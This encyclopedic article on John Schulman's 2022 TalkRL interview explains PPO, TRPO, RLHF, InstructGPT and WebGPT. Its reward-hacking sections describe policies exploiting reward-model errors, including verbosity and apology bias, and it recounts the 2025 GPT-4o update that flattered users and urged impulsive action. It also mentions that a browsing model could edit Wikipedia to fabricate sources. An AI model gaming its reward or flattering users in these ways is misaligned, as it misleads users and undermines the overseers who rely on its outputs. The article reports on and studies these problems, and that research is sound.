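# John Schulman on the TalkRL podcast (2022): PPO, human feedback, WebGPT and truthful language models

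## The interview, and the algorithms Schulman was known for: TRPO and PPO, 2015–2017

John Schulman is an American artificial intelligence researcher, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the lead author of trust region policy optimization (TRPO, 2015) and proximal policy optimization (PPO, 2017), two widely used algorithms for training neural networks by trial and error. In autumn 2022 he gave an interview to TalkRL, the engineer Robin Ranjit Singh Chauhan's podcast about reinforcement learning. By then Schulman was working mostly on making large language models useful by training them on people's judgements of their answers. Six weeks after the episode came out, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a product of that work.

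Play Podcasts' *TalkRL* listing and another directory's page, *Explore every episode of the podcast TalkRL*, both date episode 38 to 18 October 2022, and the second gives its length as 44 minutes and 21 seconds. Chauhan first asks why Schulman moved to human feedback. He and Schulman spend the next half hour on WebGPT, a language model that searches the web before it answers, then on InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions, and then on truthfulness and alignment. They then discuss artificial general intelligence, take two questions from listeners, digress on patents and end with the state of reinforcement learning research.

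Schulman helped found OpenAI in December 2015, while he was finishing his doctorate at Berkeley. He left for its rival Anthropic in August 2024, then joined Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) introduced him as the startup's chief scientist in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* in September 2026.

TRPO and PPO take up very little of the interview, but they need explaining because OpenAI used PPO in the human-feedback training that most of the interview is about.

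### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent, such as a simulated robot or a program playing a video game, repeatedly chooses an action based on its situation, or *state*, and receives a number called the *reward*. The *reward function* computes this number, for example from points scored or metres walked. The *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. In Schulman's work a neural network computes those probabilities, and training adjusts the network's weights, written θ, to increase the agent's total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ slightly below 1.

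The *value function* V(s) estimates the total reward from state s onwards. The *advantage* A(s, a) is how much more reward action a leads to than that estimate. If the policy collects 10 points on average from some state, and jumping there leads to 12, then jumping has an advantage of +2. Advantages average to zero over the policy's own choices, so if some actions are better than average, others must be worse.

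A policy gradient method raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. The hard part is choosing how much to change the policy at each step. In supervised learning, where a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, too large a step does limited harm because the next batch of examples is as good as the last. An RL policy gathers its own data, so if one bad update makes a simulated walker fall over at once, the next batch consists of falls and contains little that could help it relearn walking. The advantages also describe how actions worked out under the old policy, so they become misleading once the new policy behaves very differently.

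### TRPO: a limit on how far the policy moves

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, set out to work out how large a step is safe. They start from an exact identity, due to Sham Kakade and John Langford, for the expected total reward η of a new policy π̃ in terms of the old policy π:

$$\eta(\tilde\pi)=\eta(\pi)+\sum_s d_{\tilde\pi}(s)\sum_a \tilde\pi(a\mid s)\,A_\pi(s,a)$$

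Here $d_{\tilde\pi}(s)$ is the discounted number of times the new policy visits state s. Nobody knows which states a new policy will visit until it is run, so the method substitutes the old policy's visits, which are already in the data. The result is called the surrogate, $L_\pi(\tilde\pi)$. At the old policy, the surrogate and the true reward have the same value and the same slope, so a sufficiently small step that raises one also raises the other. However, this does not determine how small the step has to be.

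The paper's main theorem fills that gap. It uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, taken at the state where the two policies differ most:

$$\eta(\tilde\pi)\;\ge\; L_\pi(\tilde\pi)-C\,D_{KL}^{\max}(\pi,\tilde\pi),\qquad C=\frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where ε is the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any state. Kakade and Langford had proved a bound of this kind only for policies that mix an old policy with a new one; the theorem covers any policy that assigns probabilities to actions. The guarantee follows quickly. When the new policy equals the old one, the KL divergence is zero and the right-hand side is exactly η(π). Whatever policy maximises the right-hand side must therefore score at least η(π) there, and its true reward is at least as high as that score. Repeat the step and performance never falls.

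C is so large that the theorem, though true, is close to useless as a recipe. With γ = 0.99 and a largest advantage of 1, C is 39,600, so changing the policy by a KL divergence of only 0.01 adds a penalty of 396. Under those assumptions, the surrogate could not rise by more than 100. Schulman and colleagues write that following the theorem would make the steps very small.

What TRPO does in practice is solve a related problem:

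$$\text{maximise}\;\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}\,\hat A\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}},\pi_\theta)\big]\le\delta$$

The fraction corrects for the old policy having collected the data, so an action that the new policy would choose twice as often gets double weight. The hat on A marks an estimate. The "trust region" in the name is the set of policies within the limit δ.

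TRPO departs from the theorem in several ways. It replaces the penalty with a fixed limit, and it limits the average KL divergence over states rather than the maximum, since enforcing a limit at every state is impractical. The theorem also assumes exact advantages, whereas TRPO estimates them from samples, and the solver uses a linear approximation of the objective and a quadratic one of the constraint. The paper therefore makes an empirical claim, that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement" on simulated swimming, hopping and walking and on Atari games played from the screen image. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later repaired part of the theory by deriving a bound that uses the average KL divergence. This bound gives a worst-case limit, depending on δ, on how much performance a single update can lose, which is weaker than a guarantee of improvement.

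### Estimating the advantage

An agent never observes an advantage, only rewards. Schulman's way of getting from one to the other, also from his Berkeley years, is generalized advantage estimation (GAE). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, use it in a version that stops at the end of each stretch of data:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\delta_t+(\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

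Each δ measures how much better or worse one step went than the value function predicted. Suppose the value function predicted 10 points, and the agent then collects 1 point and lands in a state worth 11. Ignoring the discount, δ is +2, because the step went two points better than expected. GAE adds up this δ and the later ones with shrinking weights, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast the weights shrink. At λ = 0 only the first δ counts, so the estimate is steady but includes every error in the value function. Raising λ to 1 bases the estimate on the rewards that actually followed, which removes most of that error but adds the randomness of everything that happened afterwards. Practitioners choose a value between these extremes.

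### PPO: clipping the ratio

In 2017, Schulman and colleagues called TRPO relatively complicated. It was also incompatible with dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and with designs in which the policy and the value function share one network. They wanted a method that needed only ordinary gradient steps and could make several passes over each batch of data. In their experience, making several passes with the plain policy gradient "often leads to destructively large policy updates".

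PPO's answer is to leave the constraint out and change the objective. Write ρ for the ratio between an action's new and old probability, so that ρ = 1 before any update. For each sampled action PPO maximises

$$L^{CLIP}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)\Big]$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest end of the range. (This ε is a setting of the algorithm and has nothing to do with the ε in the TRPO theorem.) The paper suggests 0.2, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2.

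Take an action whose probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.15 during the passes over one batch, a ratio of 1.5. If its advantage is +2, the unclipped term is 3.0 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The minimum is 2.4, and it stays at 2.4 however much further the probability rises, so the gradient from this sample vanishes. Now let the advantage be −2. The unclipped term is −3.0, the clipped one −2.4, and the minimum is −3.0. That number still depends on the ratio, so the gradient remains and pushes the probability back down. (An action with a negative advantage can become more likely by accident, because all actions share the same network weights and an update aimed at one of them moves others.) The same logic applies in mirror image when a probability falls:

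| Probability | Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped | Clipped | Objective | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 → 0.15 | 1.5 | +2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | none |
| 0.10 → 0.15 | 1.5 | −2 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | lowers the probability |
| 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.5 | +2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | raises the probability |
| 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | none |

So PPO stops using a sample to update the policy once the policy has moved far enough in the direction the sample supports, but keeps using it if the policy has moved the wrong way.

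The algorithm is a short loop. Several copies of the agent run the current policy for a fixed number of steps, GAE turns the rewards into advantages, and the optimiser makes several passes over the data in small batches. The new policy then replaces the old one, and the algorithm discards the data. On the first gradient step of each round, every ratio is 1, so the clip has no effect until later in the passes.

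Clipping restricts policy updates more loosely than a trust region does, and its guarantees are easy to overrate. The PPO paper's introduction describes the clipped objective as a lower bound on the policy's performance, but the later derivation supports only a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate, which can itself overstate true performance. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2019 survey, also notes that the objective in the usual form of PPO, which has no KL term, is no longer a lower bound in general, so the intuition of guaranteed improvement no longer holds. Clipping also doesn't force any probability ratio to stay inside the clipping range, since gradients from other samples can push it further out.

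The case for PPO is therefore experimental. Schulman and colleagues first compared ways of limiting the policy update on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs per task and a million time steps per run. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1.

| Restraint on the update | Best average score | Range over settings tried |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clipping | 0.82 (ε = 0.2) | 0.70 to 0.82 |
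| KL penalty that adapts during training | 0.74 | 0.68 to 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty | 0.72 | 0.62 to 0.72 |
| None | −0.39 | – |

The adaptive penalty's weight doubles when the policy has moved too far and halves when it has hardly moved. The negative score in the last row comes from one task, a simulated running cheetah, where unrestrained training left the policy far worse than the random one it started from. The large gap in this table is between training with some restraint and training with none. Clipping's lead over the adaptive penalty is much smaller, and at ε = 0.3 clipping scores slightly lower (0.70 against 0.74), so these results give little reason to credit clipping in particular.

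PPO outperformed other algorithms, including TRPO, on almost all of the robotics tasks. It was also compared with A2C and ACER on 49 Atari games, where the result depended on the measure. PPO had the highest average reward over all of training in 30 games, ACER in 18 and A2C in one. Over the last hundred episodes, ACER led in 28 games and PPO in 19. PPO learned faster, but ACER more often finished with a higher reward. ACER was also much more complicated, and simplicity was a large part of PPO's appeal. According to the paper, turning a basic policy gradient program into PPO takes a few lines of code.

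### What Schulman watched during training

PPO was still the standard choice five years later. On TalkRL, Chauhan calls it amazing that people in 2022 still use PPO in something close to its original form. Schulman replies, "Yeah, pretty much", and goes on to talk about other algorithms. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) also ranks PPO among the most popular algorithms for on-policy RL, which learns from data the current policy has just gathered.

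Schulman gave his one piece of practical advice about PPO in response to a listener's question. Eric Jang, then at Halodi Robotics, asked what to plot when debugging a large RL system, given that the data keep shifting and PPO's losses are hard to interpret. They are hard to interpret because all ratios are 1 at the start of each round and accurate advantages average zero, so the objective begins near zero however good or bad the policy is. A flat loss curve therefore doesn't show whether the policy is improving. Schulman named three other statistics to plot. He did not say how to read them, but their definitions make that fairly clear.

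Explained variance measures how well the value function predicts the rewards that follow. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the same number every time, and negative for predictions worse than that. When it is low, the advantages are mostly noise, so the policy learns largely from chance.

He also looks at how many samples get clipped. If almost none do, the updates are small and the data could probably support more learning. When a large share are clipped, the policy has reached the edge of the allowed range, and more passes over the batch will add little. The count doesn't show how far outside the range a sample is, so it treats a ratio of 1.25 the same as a ratio of 5.

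KL divergence measures the distance between the policy before and after the update. In an example from the 2017 paper, the first update on a simulated hopping robot moved the policy by about 0.02. A sudden jump well above the usual level is an early sign of the kind of update that ruins a training run, and it can happen even with clipping.

PPO can clip two changes in the same way even when their KL divergences differ greatly. In a choice between two actions, raising the probability of one from 0.10 to 0.15 gives a KL divergence of about 0.011. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.0015 gives the same ratio, 1.5, so PPO clips it in the same way, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0001. Clipping therefore limits changes to rare actions even when those changes barely affect the policy as a whole. This hardly matters for a robot with a handful of motors. It matters more for a language model, which chooses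 each token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, nearly all of them rare.

### PPO in the age of language models

Once language models became the main use of RL, researchers began to ask how much of PPO they needed. In March 2024, TalkRL ran an episode with Arash Ahmadian of Cohere that featured the paper *Back to Basics*, according to Play Podcasts. *Back to Basics* argues for returning to methods in the style of REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient algorithm from 1992.

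The part that many groups dropped was the value function. In language-model training it is usually a second network about as large as the model itself, and it has a hard job: predicting, halfway through a sentence, what score the finished answer will get. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper in 2024 and used a year later to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, does without it. For each question the model writes a group of G answers, and each answer gets a reward R. The advantage of answer i is

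$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If one answer out of four is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. PPO's clipped ratio stays in place.

GRPO's advantage estimate is closely related to GAE. If the only reward comes at the end of the answer and γ and λ are both 1, the intermediate predictions in GAE's sum of surprises cancel. This leaves the final reward minus V(s), the predicted value at that point in the text. GRPO replaces that prediction with the group's average reward and rescales the result. This estimate is coarser because every token in an answer gets the same advantage, even those in a sound first half followed by a blunder. When all the answers in a group earn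 the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

The 2015 TRPO paper contains a forerunner of the idea. Besides ordinary sampling, Schulman and colleagues described a "vine" method, which returns the agent to one state several times, tries several actions from it and compares the results. One version of their estimator needed no baseline, which PPO gets from its value function. The method requires restoring the system to an earlier state, which they noted is typically possible only in simulation. A language model's state is just the text so far, so it can be restored by feeding in the same text again. GRPO is roughly the vine method with branching only at the initial prompt.

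Without a value function, the first of Schulman's three diagnostics, explained variance, no longer applies because there are no value predictions to check. The other two, the clipped share and the KL divergence, carry over unchanged. According to daily.dev's summary, an interview with Schulman from his time at Thinking Machines covered why value functions are currently unpopular in RL. Whether long tasks will bring them back is an open question. The 2015 theory has lasted better than the value function. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) still starts from the TRPO lower bound to train language-model agents, and interprets it as Schulman did, to mean that raising the surrogate raises the true reward as long as the policy does not move too far.

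## Training language models on human preferences, 2020–2022

Schulman turned from robots and video games to language models because of GPT-3, which OpenAI finished training in 2020. On TalkRL he says he "was blown away by how smart it was" and saw that the next problem was to make such models useful. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next token of internet text, so it continued a prompt with whatever seemed likely to follow. When OpenAI researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments. In Schulman's view, it imitated its training text and did not necessarily do what the user wanted, so a better objective could improve it a lot.

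Schulman's other reason was that a programmer can write a reward function for a simulator, but no such code exists for a good summary or a helpful answer. Outside simulators, he says, people have to judge whether what the system did was good, which is harder for some tasks than for others.

In an interview with Kara Manke of UC Berkeley after ChatGPT's release, Schulman credited the method to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, who used human preferences to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, and to OpenAI's later work on summarising text. He said he then decided to "jump on the bandwagon".

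### From comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Schulman describes it, starts with demonstrations. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the language model learns to imitate them. The model then writes several answers to the same prompt, people choose the ones they prefer, and another network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices. An RL algorithm (PPO, in OpenAI's case) trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. After a little RL, the scores become less reliable because the language model's answers now differ from the ones people compared. So people compare new answers, the researchers refit the reward model, and RL resumes.

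The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r. Training treats the difference between two scores as a prediction: the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss for one comparison is

$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\big(r_{\text{preferred}}-r_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

Suppose the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one 1. The predicted preference is σ(1), or 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the person had chosen the other answer, the model would have given that choice a probability of 27%, and the loss would have been 1.31. Training lowers the average loss, so the comparisons the model predicts badly change the model most. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss, so the zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI therefore shifted the scores before RL so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

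RL then maximises this score minus a penalty:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and π_start is the model after it was trained to imitate the demonstrations. The log term, averaged over the new policy's answers, is that policy's KL divergence from π_start. TRPO limits the size of each update, but many small updates can still move a policy far from where it started. This penalty instead measures the policy's distance from π_start, because the reward model was trained mostly on answers from models close to π_start and its scores are less reliable for other answers.

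OpenAI set β to 0.02, which is a light penalty. If the new policy is 100 times as likely as the starting model to write some answer, the answer loses 0.09 points of reward. One extra point of reward offsets the penalty for a log ratio of 50, which is enough to make every token in a 100-token answer about 1.65 times as likely as before.

### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied this pipeline to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Schulman is a co-author, but he told Chauhan that he "wasn't a core contributor" and had mostly helped with the RL infrastructure and training details.

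OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts, the rankings covered 33,000, and RL used 31,000 with no human labels. For each ranking, a labeller ordered between four and nine answers, which yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one pool, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they trained on all comparisons from the same prompt together.

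The contractors wrote the first prompts, because customers rarely gave instructions to plain GPT-3. Customers wrote most of the later prompts in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying its models. OpenAI repeatedly notified them there that it might train on their data. The researchers removed personal information from the training prompts and tested the models on prompts from other customers.

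Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Training on instructions alone did not account for the gain. Labellers preferred InstructGPT in 78% of comparisons with a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and 79% with one fine-tuned on T0. Both datasets are large collections of public language tasks phrased as instructions.

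Schulman says on the podcast that the trained model is "as good as a model that's a hundred times bigger". The paper supports him on labellers' preferences. On customers' prompts, they preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is 135 times its size. But this result doesn't carry over to ability in general. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, the small InstructGPT scored 55%, the same as GPT-3 of its own size, while the large GPT-3 scored 78%.

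RLHF also made the model worse at some things. Ouyang and colleagues gave these results for the 175-billion-parameter models, without examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | RLHF | InstructGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension, F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reasoning over passages, F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
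| HellaSwag (% correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The last two columns differ only in that, for InstructGPT, the researchers mixed GPT-3's original training text into the RL updates. This recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation but little on DROP, where most of the loss was already present in the model trained only on demonstrations. With examples in the prompt, InstructGPT came much closer to GPT-3 on DROP, scoring 33.3 against 35.3. In a test on the smallest model, strengthening the KL penalty instead did not undo the losses, even at 100 times the usual value.

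The computation was cheap. Training the largest InstructGPT with RL took 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2% of the 3,640 that GPT-3 had taken.

### The rater as the unknown part of the system

Late in the interview, Schulman compares RLHF to model-based RL. In model-based RL, an agent learns a model of its environment, such as where a robot's arm ends up after a given motor command, and then practises against the model instead of the real environment. When a language model writes an answer, it is trivial to predict how each new token changes the text, since the token is added to the end. The human rater's judgement is unknown, so the reward model predicts it, and RLHF amounts to practice against a simulated rater.

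Schulman calls RLHF a kind of offline RL, meaning RL from a fixed dataset, because the comparisons are collected beforehand. Offline methods typically learn from old behaviour, but RLHF runs PPO on fresh answers scored by the reward model. He thinks the main difference from earlier model-based work is that the policy has to change less, because the pretrained model is already so good.

I find no better account than this one of where RLHF goes wrong.

 

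A policy trained in a faulty simulator learns to exploit the faults. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same problem in statistical terms, defining reward hacking as reaching answers with high predicted reward but without correspondingly high true utility. This gap can arise because the reward model mispredicts the rater's preference or because the rater prefers an answer that isn't better, and Schulman raises both possibilities.

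### Exploiting the reward model

Schulman says the policy will exploit errors in the reward model and eventually find adversarial examples, meaning answers that score highly for bad reasons. He considers this worse than ordinary failure on unfamiliar inputs because RL searches for such answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) documents a simple case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

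*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which appeared in the same month as the podcast, measured the effect. Because the experiments would have needed a huge number of human judgements, the researchers used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They optimised a language model against a proxy using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. They then checked the results with the gold model.

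The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold scores fit two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the methods, and this β is not the penalty weight above. Roughly, α reflects the early gain and β the later damage. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero, meaning no net gain, at twice that distance. The RL curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation.

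The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The RL formula has weaker support, and its infinite slope at d = 0 cannot be right.

In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping the training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times made no difference.

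One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, according to a small proxy, was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which scored 0.90 with the proxy and −0.34 with the gold model. These two results match what Schulman described, but the best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes that scored 0.55 with the gold model, higher than the sponge. The gold model is itself flawed, and the curves show how far one reward model drifts from another rather than from people's preferences.

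Random error alone would not make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing answers that score one point higher on the proxy then raises the gold score by half a point on average, so the answers still get better. They get worse only if the proxy is wrong in a more systematic way, and Gao and colleagues suggest answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and RL will lengthen the policy's answers past the point where longer is better. They had seen such very long answers in other InstructGPT experiments.

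Their RL formula also estimates the gain from collecting fresh comparisons, the last step of Schulman's pipeline. Splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the gold score. This estimate relies on an assumption they did not test, that α and β stay the same from round to round.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy can safely move for a given number of comparisons. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory the achievable gain grows roughly as

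$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. K should therefore grow only as fast as log M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but only doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by about 40% if constants are ignored. The measured gains fit this form well. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fits almost equally well, but that too is very slow growth. Buying more comparisons is an expensive way to make a reward model safe to optimise.

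### Biased raters

In both experiments the gold model is right by definition, so neither can show what happens when raters favour the wrong answers. Schulman worries about that more than about noise. He says noise has to stay below some threshold, but a large noisy dataset can be as good as a smaller clean one. Random errors tend to cancel out, but a preference that most raters share does not, and the reward model learns it more precisely with more data.

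The evidence on noise supports Schulman. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and the method still worked. When Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed a third of the labels, the gain still followed roughly the same curve. But their noise was independent across labels, which is the easiest kind to average out.

Schulman's example of a consistent bias is that people often prefer longer answers, which makes models very verbose. Later work supports this. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that the preference models it tested favoured verbose answers 60.1% of the time and answers with more visible structure 89.5% of the time. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the most common form of reward hacking is exploiting style, especially length.

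Schulman's remedy is to instruct raters to reward brevity, but instructions can also create biases. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to reward humility about what one knows, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why the model hedged so much. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that nobody could accurately predict the result.

Corrections to the data have overshot in a similar way. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports length bias in every reward model tested, but not always in the same direction. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward long answers, scored short wrong answers higher than correct ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias shifts optimisation pressure onto others. It cites work in which two methods of removing length bias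 more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

Raters also tend to favour agreeable answers. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this and the other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

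Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But the user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it shared the bias it was meant to detect. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began a full rollback the next day.

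OpenAI calls this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI published no experiment isolating the effect of the ratings. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when users' ratings are good.

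## WebGPT and the problem of truthful answers, 2021–2026

Raters can reward true answers only if they can tell which are true. Few people can do that across science, history and current events, so raters may reward whichever answer sounds better. OpenAI tried to give raters sources they could check by building WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searches the web and cites what it finds.

On TalkRL, Schulman traces the idea for WebGPT to World of Bits, an early OpenAI project that tried to train agents to operate a web browser from the pixels on the screen. It was "way too early", and OpenAI dropped it for a few years. The idea became worth another try after GPT-3, because a language model can work from the text of a page. OpenAI also had a new reason to try it, since GPT-3 produced plausible nonsense when prompted the wrong way. The team began with TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and found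 that web search raised the model's accuracy fairly easily. They then moved on to questions that need a paragraph or more to answer.

### A browser made of text

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes the browser the model uses. At each step, the model receives a written summary containing the question, its past actions and the visible part of the current page. It replies with a command, such as searching Bing, following a link, finding a phrase, scrolling or going back. The summary is the model's only memory from one step to the next.

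The important command is "quote", which saves a passage with the page's title and domain. Browsing ends when the model issues a stop command or reaches a limit on actions or quoted text. The model then receives the question and its saved quotes, and writes an answer with numbered citations. In RL, browsing and writing form one episode, with the reward model's score at the end.

Most questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. To stop the model copying answers, the researchers removed links to Reddit and Quora and blocked pages that shared ten consecutive words with the question. The browser could only search and follow links. The researchers point out that a model with access to web forms could edit Wikipedia to create its own source.

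Fifty-six contractors produced about 6,200 demonstrations of people using the browser and 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. OpenAI used them in the pipeline it later applied to InstructGPT. The results for the 175-billion-parameter models were:

| Model | Compared with | Raters preferred the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-64 | Human demonstrators' answers | 56% |
| Best-of-64 | Reddit's highest-voted answers | 69% |
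| Best-of-64 | Model trained only on demonstrations | 68% |
| RL | Model trained only on demonstrations | 58% |

Nakano and colleagues put more weight on the 56% than on the 69%. The demonstrators had the same browser and much the same instructions as the model, whereas many Reddit answers are low-effort, and people go to ELI5 for original explanations rather than summaries of web pages.

The researchers also tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that invite a popular misconception. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. It did better than GPT-3 but worse than people. The second figure is more useful because "I have no comment" counts as true. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave that reply 49% of the time, while WebGPT almost always tried to answer. Sometimes WebGPT relied on a very unreliable source, as when it wrote that the power of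 thought can make a wish come true.

### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

The best WebGPT model used best-of-n sampling instead of reinforcement learning (RL). For each question, the model trained on demonstrations browsed and answered 64 times. Schulman calls this method searching against the reward model. He compares the task to a contextual bandit, an RL problem with a single step, in which the question is the situation and a whole answer is the action. That makes it easy to draw many answers and rank them.

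Best-of-n did better than RL while changing the model's behaviour less. If no two answers get the same score, picking the best of n gives a policy whose KL divergence from the original is

$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is about 3.2 for n = 64. OpenAI stopped PPO at a divergence of about 12. On the reward model's scale, a 68% preference corresponds to a lead of 0.75 points and a 58% preference to 0.32, so RL moved the model nearly four times as far for less than half the gain.

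Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-64 did better than RL. With 64 attempts, the model can visit many more websites, and the reward model scores the results after the browsing is done. The reward model was also trained mostly on answers from imitation and best-of-n models, which may have made it easier for RL to exploit. Combining the two methods added little. Best-of-64 uses 64 times as much computation per question, however, and RL did help when little computation was available for answering.

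### Citations as an aid to raters

Schulman argued for citations mainly because they helped the raters, who "didn't necessarily know anything about these topics" but had to judge detailed answers. The raters could check whether the cited source supported a statement, instead of having to work out where the model might have got each idea.

OpenAI's instructions relied heavily on this. Contractors only had to establish whether a claim was supported, meaning that a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge, and not whether it was true.

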